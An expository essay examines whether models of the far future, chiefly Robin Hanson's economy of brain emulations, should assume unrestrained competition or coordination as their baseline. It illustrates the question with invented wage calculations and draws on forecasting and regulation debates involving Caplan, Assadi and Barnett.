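# Competition or Coordination as the Default Assumption in Models of the Far Future

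## What a baseline does in a model of the far future

A baseline is an assumption that a model starts from and departs from only when someone gives a reason. Economists, climate scientists and budget officials all use baselines, because nobody can model a society without fixing most of its features in advance. Writers who model a far future in which technologies that do not yet exist have remade the economy must choose whether to assume that its actors (states, firms, cities, individual minds) compete without any common restraint or that something holds them together. This choice matters more than most because it often determines the results, even though nobody knows which assumption will turn out to be true.

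The most detailed example comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who models an economy of "ems". An em is a computer emulation of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell responds to signals, and run the model on a computer, where it should behave as the original person would. An em is a file, so anyone who holds it can copy it, and each copy starts with all the training of the original. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), an early essay that calls ems "uploads", gives three conditions for an explosion in their number: enough of them must want to make copies, have the money to do so, and have permission. The first two depend on psychology and technology, but permission depends on politics, about which the modeller has to make an assumption.

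### One job, with and without a cap on copies

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a formula for the wage that competition would leave for any type of job. In symbols:

w = h + T/n + p

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and p is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work. If the wage were above this sum, somebody could make one more copy, pay for its hardware and its share of the training, and keep the difference. Each new copy lowers the wage a little, and the copying stops when the wage has fallen to the sum.

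Contract lawyers, the trade Hanson used in 1994, can illustrate how far the wage can fall. In this example, which uses invented numbers, hardware costs $2,000 a year per em and the extra payoff is $500. Training costs $1 million a year once spread over a career, and all the copies share that cost. Clients spend a total of $2.5 billion a year on contract lawyers, however many there are, so the wage is $2.5 billion divided by the number of lawyers. With 20,000 lawyers, each earns $125,000, but one more copy costs only about $2,550 a year, so people keep making copies. They stop at just under a million lawyers, when each earns about $2,501, of which training accounts for about one dollar.

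If a world authority enforces a limit of 20,000 copies, the wage stays at $125,000, about fifty times the cost of a copy. Hardware and training cost the same as before, and the lawyers are still copies of the same person, so the formula still gives the cost of a copy correctly. But the wage no longer falls to that cost, because nobody may make the extra copies that would undercut the rest. The gap would be smaller if clients were more sensitive to price. If halving the wage quadrupled the number of lawyers they hired, the same cap would hold the wage near $17,700. Who receives the difference between the wage and the cost depends on the design of the cap. An authority that auctioned the 20,000 licences could collect most of it and leave the ems little better off than before.

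Hanson's own estimate is looser than the formula. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), the book-length version of the model, puts almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once about a thousand scanned humans and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available. With the invented numbers, that would cap those wages at around $8,000. Hanson presents the low wage as a conditional result. He writes that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent it, though he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. In a passage that Econlib reprinted, he assumes that enough ems will copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they "have not organized to avoid competing with each other".

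In the 1994 essay, a few lawyers willing to copy themselves are enough to make the wage collapse, even if most refuse, because those few and their copies can supply the whole market. A footnote adds that there must be too many willing lawyers for them to conspire to keep their pay up.

The formula describes a market in equilibrium, and the transition to it may look quite different. In the growth model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, human wages rise at first as computers improve, because machines make the remaining human jobs more productive. Wages fall only later, when machines take over most jobs. The argument also doesn't depend on brain scans. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AI able to do almost any human job) and finds it highly plausible that human wages will end up below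 subsistence once land and energy become the scarce inputs. The same question about permission applies to any worker that a factory can make cheaply.

### The competition regime and the coordination regime

A regime is the set of conditions a model's actors operate under. In the competition regime, no authority or agreement stops actors from adopting whatever gives them an advantage. In the coordination regime, a government, an agreement or a widely shared set of rules stops them from adopting some advantageous practices. The million lawyers earning $2,501 each are in the competition regime, and the 20,000 earning $125,000 each are in the coordination regime.

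No plausible authority would forbid every advantageous practice, and real worlds mix competition and coordination, practice by practice and place by place. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of the campaign to limit CFCs, the industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer. States coordinated on that one practice while they went on competing in trade and arms. In the em economy, one city might cap its number of lawyers while its neighbour did not, and whether the neighbour would then undo the cap is among the most disputed points in this debate. A rule can also apply everywhere without changing the wage. If every government forbade running an em without its consent, that would be coordination on a serious matter, but contract lawyers would still earn $2,501 as long as enough of them consented. For any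 given result, the modeller has to ask whether there is a rule on the practice that drives it.

Competition can also be restrained to different degrees. Bayesian Investor's 2016 review of Hanson's *The Age of Em* notes that ems have some power to restrain wage competition, though less than they would like, and raises the question of whether this puts wages 50% above subsistence or 1%. If hardware costs $2,000, those wages are $3,000 and $2,020. Both are low, but an em with a third of its pay to spare lives rather differently from one with almost nothing to spare.

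Competition within enforced rules does not count as the competition regime. Firms under one legal system compete hard for customers, but they may not burn down a rival's warehouse or sell goods under a rival's name, and the legislature can add further prohibitions. The 20,000 licensed lawyers may compete just as hard, but their competition determines only which ems hold the licences and which clients they win, not the number of lawyers, which sets the wage. Assadi distinguishes competition that some actor set up deliberately, for a purpose, from competition that emerged from uncoordinated actions that served no common purpose. A modeller therefore cannot infer the competition regime merely because a future society has markets, elections or ambitious people.

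It also matters whether the actors are firms or countries. Two firms in one country share a legal system, but two countries may have no equivalent. An economy that spans several countries can therefore be orderly within each one while the competition regime holds between them.

The competition regime is also distinct from its possible outcome. Assadi's paper is about what it calls an "evolutionary future", one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The competition regime can lead to such a future but does not guarantee it. A world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defence over attack could each prevent it. The first two are forms of the coordination regime, and the boundary between them is blurred. Assadi is unsure whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or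 several, and a worldwide confederation would raise the same doubt. A strong defensive advantage could prevent an evolutionary future without coordination. A city that nobody could conquer, and that lived off its own resources, could keep 20,000 well-paid lawyers for as long as it liked, even if no rule bound anyone outside its walls.

### Four things "baseline" can mean

A modeller who calls the competition regime the baseline could mean that it is the most probable case, or only that it is the easiest to analyse. The modeller could also mean that it is what happens if nobody intervenes, or what happens if present policy continues. These four cases may be much the same over a year or two, but over the period in which ems might arrive they can differ, with a different wage for the contract lawyers in each.

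A modeller looking for the most probable case has to weigh evidence about politics as well as costs. Hanson told io9 that minimum-wage laws could force pay up, but that employers would be tempted to evade them with hidden copies, so enforcement might have to be draconian. The article also reports that many jurisdictions would eventually regulate many things. Someone who gave weight to both points might expect a cap that is partly evaded, with, say, 20,000 licensed lawyers and another 230,000 working in secret, which fits neither pure regime. If all 250,000 earn the same, the wage is $10,000.

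The easiest case to analyse has free copying, many buyers and many sellers, and there the answer is $2,501. Modelling a cap requires specifying its size, enforcement and loopholes, while modelling a free market requires only a supply curve and a demand curve. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson explains that the scenario's parameters are either the most likely values or simple ones that support further analysis. He gives competitive, lightly regulated markets as an example but doesn't say which reason applies. Hanson (2012) was more explicit in a conference talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, calling low-regulation competition economists' "standard reference point" and adding that starting from it was neither an argument against regulation nor a prediction that power would stay dispersed. Hanson has other reasons for the assumption, some of which concern probability. But ease of analysis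 depends on economists' tools, so it alone gives no evidence about future wages.

A baseline can describe what happens if nobody intervenes, which is the sense closest to Hanson's stated method. The book looks for what is likely "if no special effort is made to avoid it", in the words Econlib quotes, and in a talk also called *The Age of Em*, Hanson described supply and demand as the economist's picture of a world where no one is in charge. But it is hard to decide whose actions count as intervention. The 1994 essay points out that a family of copies might centralise its decisions about how many copies to make, in order to control prices. If one such family wins the trust of nearly all clients and stops at 100,000 lawyers, the wage is $25,000 without any government action. The free market also depends on a good deal of intervention. Investors lend the money for new copies only if courts will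 enforce the debts, and Hanson worried about pirates who might steal a single copy and put millions more to work as slaves, so many lawyers might earn nothing if there were no police at all.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, assumes in its baseline that current tax and spending laws will generally stay in place. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains that the agency does not try to predict how Congress will amend them. Given that assumption, CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, so its baseline combines a legal assumption that may well prove false with a best guess about everything else. CBO (2021) therefore states that the baseline "is not a forecast of future budgetary outcomes".

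Even so, people can disagree about what continues. In 2025 the US Senate considered a tax bill while earlier tax cuts were due to expire that December. The bill's tax title added nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits over 2025–2034 measured against current law, but against a baseline adjusted by the Senate's budget chairman it reduced them by $0.3 trillion, before interactions with other parts of the bill (CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025)). The adjusted baseline treated the expiring cuts as already extended, so extending them cost nothing (Newsday 2025). The choice of baseline changed the sign of the estimate even though the bill's text was fixed and the period was only ten years.

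No current law deals specifically with ems, so courts could treat them as persons or as software, and either ruling could be seen as continuing present policy. If ems were persons, existing labour law might apply, and a minimum wage of $15,000 would leave work for about 167,000 lawyers. If they were software, their owners would pay for hardware and training but owe no wage.

Climate researchers have faced the same ambiguity. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, lets a baseline scenario assume either no climate policy or the policies already in place or planned, and warns that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts (IPCC's *Glossary*). An older entry, in the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, notes that the phrase "business as usual" had fallen out of favour because the idea is hard to fathom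 in century-long projections. The idea is even harder to apply to models of an em economy.

### Who has to supply the argument

The choice of baseline also determines who bears the burden of proof, because whoever departs from the accepted default has to supply the argument. If competition is the default, a critic who expects a cap on copying must explain who would impose it, how they would catch hidden copies, and why no city would opt out, while the modeller who reports $2,501 need not explain anything. If coordination is the default, the modeller must explain why governments that regulate lawyers today would let anyone make a million copies of one. Philosophers and lawyers have competing theories of how to allocate this burden, but under any of them it should matter which kind of baseline the modeller is using. A modeller who assumes free copying because it is easy to analyse, and then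 asks critics to prove it improbable, is treating a convenient assumption as a forecast.

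## The case for assuming competition

There are reasons to assume competition besides convenience. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson explains how the few lawyers willing to copy themselves could come to supply the whole market, and why he expected that a ban would only delay them.

In the essay's example, a contract lawyer has no strong feelings about having more people like her around. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy needs no starting money, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. Lawyers who reason this way go on making copies, "if not forcibly prevented", until the wage falls to their minimum. The lawyer with the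 lowest minimum stops last, so everyone's wage falls to her minimum.

Copying can drive down wages even if only one lawyer in a thousand is willing to do it. Suppose that 20 of the 20,000 contract lawyers in the earlier example will copy themselves at almost any wage, while the other 19,980 never copy themselves and leave the trade if the wage drops below $50,000. Hanson told io9 that the em economy might double every month. If the 20 willing lawyers double at that rate, they and their copies number about 20,500 after ten months, and the wage has halved to about $62,000. After fifteen months they number about 655,000, the wage is about $3,800, and everyone else has left.

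Few capable people today would work for subsistence pay, and Hanson grants that this would keep wages up if people's values stayed the same, but he expects them to change. A copy takes on its original's values far more reliably than a child does a parent's, so each round of copying leaves a population that minds low pay less. Lenders would speed this up by seeking the borrowers most likely to repay, able people with "extreme and pliable values". Hanson thinks that if drugs or torture could also change a copy's values usefully, someone would probably use them, though he suspects that ordinary human variety would make that unnecessary.

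This process favours the values that bring a family of copies the highest long-term return on its investments, which can include investments in skill and rest. Ems who are reluctant to copy themselves end up with a shrinking share of the world's wealth, while those who copy themselves excessively because they like the company become numerous for a while and then run short of money.

Hanson believes the same pressure acts on ordinary humans, but too slowly to matter yet. His example is the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century. If all nine survive and marry within the group, its population multiplies by 4.5 in a generation. Ems that doubled every month would grow as much in a little over two months.

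### What a ban would achieve

Hanson thought voters might well get uploading or copying banned, since those who objected to genetic modification and to competition from foreign workers would object even more to "machine-people" with strange values. But without a world government or strong agreements among many countries, some country would eventually develop uploads anyway, so a ban would only delay the transition. Even a world government might miss copies that used cryptography to hide.

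Hanson expected a ban to cause only a delay because repeated doubling would make up for the lost copiers. If a ban stops all but one in a thousand willing copiers, those remaining need ten more doublings to reach the same number, which takes ten months at one doubling a month. This weakest-link argument assumes that the exempt country can keep growing and selling its ems' work whatever its neighbours do, which is open to dispute.

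Hanson also thought delay would do harm. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the ban, so the eventual change would be more sudden, and the first ems would have a larger advantage over latecomers. If politicians felt they had to act, he advised them to tax ems and their copies and give the money to those who lost out. But a country that taxes copies can lose business to one that doesn't, just as a country that bans them can. The tax has a better chance of working only because employers save less by avoiding it. If it adds $300 to an em's yearly cost of $2,500, an employer saves $300 per em by moving abroad, whereas escaping a cap that holds the wage at $125,000 saves more than $120,000. So the 1994 argument is strong only against rules that cost a great deal to obey.

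### Three reasons for a low-regulation baseline

By the time he was writing *The Age of Em*, Hanson had three reasons for assuming little regulation, all of which appear in the interview with io9. They were that low-regulation scenarios are easier to analyse, that a competitive em economy would select against places that handicapped themselves, and that people need "a clear idea of what is likely if we do nothing" before they decide where to intervene. Each reason supports a different meaning of "baseline", and only the selection argument bears on how probable the competition regime is.

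Ease of analysis is a reason to use competition as a baseline, in the sense of the simplest case. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that he wants a simple baseline "from which it is easiest to project variations", and expects the actual future to be stranger still. According to the chapter summaries on the book's website, the book briefly discusses variations near the end, including stronger global governance and laws that restrict copying. Hanson accepted in his 2012 talk that a model can be easy to solve and still be wrong.

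He has since made the point better in a podcast interview with David Wright, *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, where he called competition "one of the most robust things we can use to predict outcomes" in strange worlds. Game theory applies only to agents who can form expectations about each other's plans, but simple organisms competed for billions of years without forming any. A modeller who assumes competition therefore needs to know less about future minds, which is an advantage because nobody has met one. The assumption doesn't help with uncertainty about governments, though, because a single enforced cap raises the lawyers' wage from $2,501 to $125,000 whatever kind of minds they have. Hanson also told Wright that future agents will want to keep organisations, governance and law as tools, so the competitors he has in mind may be well-organised groups.

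The "do nothing" reason supports treating competition as a baseline in the sense of what would happen without intervention. To know what a cap on copying would achieve, one has to compare wages with and without it, even if a cap is certain to come. But governments already regulate, so doing nothing would leave many rules in force. In the book, Hanson expects the first brain scans to destroy the brain. In 1994 he suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of revival) if legal permission to dissect their brains were easier to get. He also noted that some ways of making loans to ems safe, such as refusing credit to a whole family of copies after one defaults, would have to be legal. If legislators did nothing, the em economy might start late or in an odd form.

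A defender could answer that "we" means the readers of the book, and that everyone else will act as they please. The rules that everyone else makes would then belong in the baseline, and the modeller would have to estimate how strict they are likely to be. Only the argument about selection provides any evidence on that.

### How fast selection could work

Hanson told io9 that a more competitive economy will "select more strongly against jurisdictions whose regulations create competitive disadvantages". If most governments are slow and cautious about the first ems, the em economy will grow in the few places that welcome it, and those places "would soon dominate the world".

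How soon depends on how fast the economy grows and how much the regulations cost. Suppose that everyone else's combined economy starts out R times as large as that of one permissive city. The city's economy doubles in time T, and regulation costs everyone else a share x of that growth rate. If nobody changes their rules, the city catches up with the rest of the world after a time

t = T × log₂(R) / x

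If the city starts with 1% of the world economy and regulation halves everyone else's growth rate, the city catches up in about 13 of its own doubling times. That is about thirteen months in an em economy that doubles every month, but about 200 years at the fifteen-year doubling time that Hanson gives for the industrial economy. Regulation that a country can live with for generations today could therefore ruin it within two years in an em economy.

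The formula also shows which rules would survive. *The Age of Em* suggests that the em era may last only a year or two. For the city to catch up within two years, regulation has to reduce the others' growth by at least 28%. If a rule reduced their growth by 1%, catching up would take 55 years. A tight cap on copying ems would probably exceed the 28% threshold, because Hanson expects em growth to come mostly from the growing number of ems. A rule against torturing them might slow growth very little. Some rules would help the places that adopt them, and Hanson told io9 that these are the most likely to appear. His examples were intellectual property rules that encourage innovation and auctions for the use of city land. Selection among jurisdictions therefore gives a reason to leave out rules that greatly slow growth, but not to assume low regulation in general.

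The contract lawyers' wage would fall even if the permissive city conquered no one. In Hanson's history of past economic transitions, latecomers were increasingly able to copy the first movers, and a government that saw its share of the world economy collapsing might repeal its cap.

The economist Bryan Caplan disputed the growth rate on which all this depends. In a review published by Econlib (2016), he wrote that hundreds of bottlenecks slow growth in the real world, and that something as simple as zoning could be enough to slow it. He expected Hanson to answer that the em economy would start wherever the rules were most favourable, but argued that even those places have plenty of regulatory hurdles, especially for technologies that threaten those in power.

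Caplan quoted Hanson's answer in a second post, *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*. Hanson accepted that regulation would delay the start of the em economy but said his book was mainly about what happens after people overcome the obstacles. He asked whether Caplan thought they never would, even when doing so might let a city or nation dominate the world. Caplan replied that doubling the economy every month requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He put the chance of such growth, if ems arrived, at one in a million at most.

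Hanson and Caplan disagree about T more than about politics. Caplan wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. At twice the current rate, the doubling time would be about seven and a half years, and the permissive city would need about a century to catch up. Its rivals would then have a much better chance to negotiate a treaty, or to decide that they could live with being somewhat poorer, than in the thirteen months that Hanson's estimate implies. So a modeller who finds that estimate hard to believe should also put less trust in selection among jurisdictions.

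Scott Alexander raised a related doubt in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Hanson often predicts that competition will push future people towards the best institutions, and Alexander called this "a dangerous assumption for futurology". He compared it to the engineer John Watkins's prediction in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q as inefficient. Hanson has spent decades promoting prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, with mixed success. If they are as useful as he believes, competition has been slow to spread them. The formula implies this slowness at today's growth rates, so it is only weak evidence against the em model. But it shows that a modeller can't assume an institution will spread just because it seems efficient.

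Hanson's stated confidence is modest. Slate Star Codex quotes him as expecting his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% without that condition. Neither figure is the probability of the competition regime.

### Why weak rules might not help

*The Age of Em* also argues that humanity can't deliberately choose its future just by refusing to act as evolution would favour, as some people hope. Evolution, Hanson writes, "needs only variation and differential selection", so the population will change as long as people differ and some leave more descendants than others. Preventing this would require global control over almost all reproduction. A limit that some people can avoid favours those who are good at avoiding it, and a system that hands out reproductive rights in proportion to political power favours those who are good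 at getting and keeping power.

The argument suggests that a partly evaded cap on lawyers would be unstable. In the earlier example, 20,000 licensed lawyers and 230,000 secret ones brought the wage down to $10,000. The ems who hide best will make the most copies, so the secret workforce should grow and become harder to detect, and the wage should fall gradually towards $2,501. A modeller who accepted this would have a reason to expect many mixed cases to end up in the competition regime.

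The argument's weak point is its assumption that evaders improve faster than the police. Hanson's description of em cities suggests some limits on hiding, because the cities draw in rivers of iced water for cooling and their waste heat drives hot winds up into tall clouds. A few thousand secret ems might fit in an ordinary building, but a secret workforce of billions would be hard to miss. An authority that couldn't find every copy might still find the large sites and keep the wage well above the cost of hardware.

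Hanson's judgement that strong coordination is unlikely rests mainly on people's limited ability to coordinate today. He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that "global coordination is very hard". In the book he writes that the coordination needed to control reproduction worldwide is "beyond our meager abilities" now and for a long while, though he adds that these abilities have greatly improved over time. He expects ems within roughly a century, and the sooner they arrive, the more today's failures of coordination count as evidence.

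### The spread of farming

Competition seems to have overridden what people wanted in at least one large historical case. Assadi's example is the shift from hunting and gathering to farming. Farmers got more food from a given area of land, so their societies could support more people. When growing populations brought them into conflict with foragers over land, the farmers tended to win. The foragers had to move away, take up farming or die, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

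Early farmers were worse nourished than foragers and had more disease. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson attributes this partly to farmers living closer together and having less varied diets and exercise. Their work was also harder and more tedious. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because nobody chose farming for humanity as a whole. Each band that took up farming chose for itself, but its neighbours' choices had already changed what would happen if it refused.

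The spread of farming is good evidence that a practice can spread even though it makes most people's lives worse. This matters for the em model because critics might otherwise suppose that ems would never let their wages fall to subsistence. But it is much weaker evidence that future actors will lack a common restraint. Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across continents, so competition was the only regime available to them. Assadi acknowledges that the technology for a world government did not exist for most of history, and that this arguably limits what we can learn about the future from the past. The history is also somewhat uncertain, since Assadi presents competition between communities as a plausible reading of the evidence on how farming spread.

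### Why the present may mislead

Modern societies keep many rules that seem to put them at a disadvantage, which is a problem for the view that selection removes such rules. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. This leads to medical costs and lost working hours. Some political constitutions and features of the world religions have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

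Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. The first is that it depends on wealth. Average income is now far above subsistence, so societies can afford to pursue aims that don't help them compete. But a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, and once growth stops, a rising population could use up the surplus. Hanson calculates in *The Age of Em* that if the last century's growth continued for a million years, the economy would grow by a factor of 10 to the power of 3,000, which seems physically impossible. With his own fifteen-year doubling time, the power would be even higher, about 20,000.

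The step from limited growth to poverty assumes that nothing restrains population, as Hanson makes explicit. He expects living standards near subsistence in the very long run unless a government spanning the universe regulates reproduction, or many local governments that nobody can dislodge all enforce similar rules. A lasting limit on births or copies would preserve the surplus, which would leave societies free to keep other rules that use up resources. The argument therefore shows what happens if coordination on population fails, but it isn't evidence that coordination will fail. Assadi and Hanson also aren't independent sources, because Assadi cites an earlier essay by Hanson for the idea that modern wealth is a brief interlude.

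The other reason is that selection needs many rounds to spread an advantageous practice through a population, and technology now changes so quickly that a practice may stop being advantageous before it has spread. Assadi illustrates this with the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a fair criticism only if the next war will be different. Suppose that a country's restrictions on nuclear power reduced its annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point. After fifty years its economy would be about 5% smaller than it would have been without them. That gap would be too small for a rival to displace it, and by then a new source of energy might have made the restrictions irrelevant. If technology stopped changing, the same small handicap would keep accumulating for centuries.

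This reason doesn't assume that coordination fails on population, so it adds to the case. It also fits the em economy, even though that economy doubles in size every month. Hanson attributes most of that growth to the rising number of ems and less to innovation, and the typical em in *The Age of Em* runs about a thousand times faster than a human. To such an em, technology would seem to change slowly, and selection could act over many rounds of copying before conditions changed.

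*Why Excess Regulation?* (Hanson, 2026) describes the world as a set of linked systems, such as species, nations and firms, that differ in how fast they can find and adopt better-adapted alternatives. Hanson writes that if influence between these systems ran equally in both directions, the faster-adapting ones would tend to tame the slower ones. Anyone who expects competition to remove costly rules needs to explain why so many remain. Assadi's point about time offers one explanation. It makes today's regulation compatible with a competitive future, but it would fit equally well with a future in which technology keeps changing and the rules stay.

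## The case that regulation is left out too readily

In 2022 and 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, argued that forecasters should expect regulation unless they have a reason not to. He cited cases like nuclear power, which many countries have restricted for decades even though the restrictions cost them money. He first criticized Bio Anchors, a model that uses trends in computing power to estimate when AI could transform the economy. Its author had acknowledged that the model did not cover outside events that might halt AI research, but Barnett thought regulation could be one of the largest influences on the date.

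Suppose a model predicts that a technology will arrive in 15 years if nobody regulates it. If there is an even chance that regulation adds 20 years, the delay Barnett used as his example, the average forecast rises to 25 years. Barnett accepted that a conditional forecast isn't misleading if the forecaster states the condition at the outset. Otherwise, readers will take 15 years as the prediction.

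### Why Barnett expects rules

Barnett argued that to transform an economy, AI would have to take over much of management and so make a great many decisions that no human approves. He doubted that voters, politicians and ethics committees would stand by while this happened. In his view, most people don't want a technology to upend their lives, so they would demand rules once that looked imminent. He expected the early rules to deal with job losses, unreliable systems and terrorists, and later ones to become stricter as AI improved.

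By 2023 Barnett was calling the opposite assumption "inattentive humanity". In a scenario Marius Hobbhahn published in 2022, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert objected that a new, poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten people far more than oil spills, which are familiar. Barnett agreed, and he became more confident when official interest in AI surged in 2023.

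The argument depends on AI arriving gradually, over years in which millions of people use it and can see where it is heading. By contrast, in 2011 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement whose program learns to rewrite itself and becomes vastly more capable within weeks or hours, too fast for any legislature to respond. Hanson's em economy falls between the two. Everyone could watch brain scanning improve for decades, but once the first ems were at work, their economy might double every month.

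Barnett gave precedents for both light and heavy regulation. Cars, aeroplanes, electricity and computers changed daily life while governments imposed relatively few rules on their introduction. But governments have tightly restricted nuclear power, human cloning, the genetic engineering of humans and military weapons, and engineers often refuse to work on these for fear of a public backlash. Four cases on each side don't show how likely regulation is, so a modeller has to ask which group a new technology resembles. Cloning a person would earn nobody much money, so a ban costs a country little. Copying a contract lawyer might offend many of the same people, but it would also be extremely profitable. Nuclear power is a better precedent for ems than cloning is, because voters have long tolerated expensive restrictions on it.

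Barnett disputed the claim that nobody can slow AI down, arguing that governments could limit the production of advanced chips, which would raise prices and delay AI. These chips come from a few factories that cost billions of dollars each, and he thought no such factory could escape the notice of an international task force. Governments could limit ems in the same way. A million em contract lawyers at $2,000 a year each need $2 billion worth of hardware a year, so an authority that rationed chips could limit their number without finding any hidden copies.

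The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that this kind of control would last. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium, because the core techniques are well known and rival states can match the leading systems within months. Even with uranium as a bottleneck, they add, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They may underrate chips, since a state that knows the techniques still needs machines to run them. But a limit on new chips would not affect those already in use. If software improves so that each chip can run more ems, the authority would also have to keep tightening the limit.

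Another objection is that whoever builds powerful AI first will gain so much that no government will hold back. Barnett found this plausible but thought it too pessimistic about international coordination. Nuclear weapons also rewarded the first mover, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell concluded that only a world government could stop nations from building and using them. Barnett thinks events did not support that conclusion. The example supports his view better on use than on possession, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but nine states now have them. Barnett has also replied that the reasoning in the weakest-link argument would lead to false conclusions in other cases.

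Barnett predicted regulation but did not recommend it. He described himself as quite pessimistic about heavy-handed rules for AI and worried that governments would lock in bad ones. His example was the US copyright law of 1998, which made it illegal to get around digital locks even when the copying was lawful. Some critics blame that law for discouraging research on cryptography. He still gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful AI models.

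Forecasters can easily confuse what they expect with what they want. A modeller may think a cap on ems would be foolish, but that is not a reason to leave it out of a model. A commenter on Barnett's 2023 essay suggested that many people who write about AI risk are libertarians with a low opinion of government, and so assume that it will do nothing. Barnett said he broadly shared that background but still expected governments to regulate a frightening new technology, if not always wisely.

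### Whether the rules would come in time

A commenter who replied to Barnett in 2022 thought people would react too late. People tend to play down a machine's intelligence once it exists, so each advance in AI causes less alarm than it should. Nuclear weapons were an exception, because Hiroshima frightened the world while there were few bombs and no nuclear power stations. The commenter attributed this to luck, and argued that most technologies that governments had regulated successfully either had caused a panic or, like human cloning, were still at an early stage.

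The same commenter feared that party politics would get in the way of regulation. In the commenter's view, governments could handle nuclear weapons and genetic engineering because those subjects had not yet divided the parties. Today, many Americans would support a dangerous technology if it helped them defeat the other side. Governments might also want powerful AI for themselves, as they had wanted nuclear weapons. Barnett answered that pandemic restrictions faded in every country except China, so partisanship probably wasn't why they faded. He guessed that rules on manufacturing particular technologies had lasted longer.

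Late rules can still work if the industry is slow. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as holding that a new technology normally goes through a period of "safety chaos" before regulators impose order, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining. Coal mines operate for decades, so rules that take twenty years to pass can still apply to them. Hanson's em era might last only a year or two, so governments would probably need rules on ems before the first em existed. Many countries did this with human cloning, banning it before anyone had cloned a person. That supports Barnett's claim that people can act before a technology arrives, though in a case where they lost little by waiting.

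### How rules spread without a treaty

A limit on chips or copying would need many governments to act together. To make a treaty, they have to agree on a text, ratify it and check each other's compliance, and each may still gain by cheating. Hanson doubts that the world could coordinate well enough to control reproduction, but he has described a much easier way for governments to end up with the same rules.

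Hanson's *The World Forager Elite* (2020) starts from the puzzle of why countries often adopt similar restrictions on technologies such as nuclear power and aviation. If nations compete, one nation's decision to give up a useful technology should make the others keener to try it. When the United States replaced property rights in radio spectrum with government control, nearly every other country copied the change and kept it for decades. China went along with the consensus against human cloning, although many people had expected it not to. In early 2020 health authorities around the world were planning to treat the new coronavirus like earlier ones, but most countries switched to lockdowns and masks after what Hanson describes as intense discussion among the world's elites.

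Hanson's explanation is that regulators everywhere share one professional culture, and that a wider culture of prominent, well-educated people influences it. These elites talk across borders, form a consensus, and press the authorities to follow it. He compares this to a band of hunter-gatherers who gossip about a problem until they agree, after which anyone who goes against the group loses status. Regulators also have reason to conform because the public will blame them far more for a failure if they departed from what other countries do.

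A simple model of a regulator who cares only about reputation can show how this works. The regulator gains credit c if a newly permitted technology succeeds and takes blame b if it fails, and the probability of failure is q. Permission is the better choice if

(1 − q) × c > q × b

Suppose that c is 1 and q is 10%. If all other countries have permitted the technology, a failure looks like bad luck and b is only 5, so the regulator compares 0.9 with 0.5 and permits it. If they have all forbidden it, a failure looks reckless and b is 20, so the regulator compares 0.9 with 2 and forbids the technology. Regulators with these incentives copy each other without enforcement, because none wants to be the exception. This fits Hanson's observation that policy now varies much more over time than from place to place.

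In the model, imitation stops if credit for success rises from 1 to 2.3, because the regulator then gains by permitting the technology even when everyone else forbids it. A government that expected ems to give it command of the world economy within two years might value success at far more than 2.3. Imitation is therefore a better reason to expect common rules on technologies with moderate benefits than on ems.

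Governments can adopt similar rules for other reasons. Hanson notes that major powers may have pressed other countries over nuclear power because it is close to weapons technology. He credits John Nye with the point that only a few countries can pursue a technology in its early years, so they set the first standards, which cautious regulators elsewhere later hesitate to defy. If the first countries able to make ems restricted copying, later ones might follow, but the same caution would lead regulators to permit copying if the first countries had allowed it freely.

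Readers of Hanson's post offered a simpler explanation: similar accidents lead to similar demands for action, and industries settle on the best practice. Hanson rejected this partly because so many authorities changed course at once in 2020 without strong new evidence. The difference matters for forecasts because countries that reached the same rule separately would adopt different rules as soon as their interests differed, whereas countries that copied each other would hesitate to do so. Conformity had limits even in 2020, when Sweden avoided a general lockdown while its neighbours imposed them.

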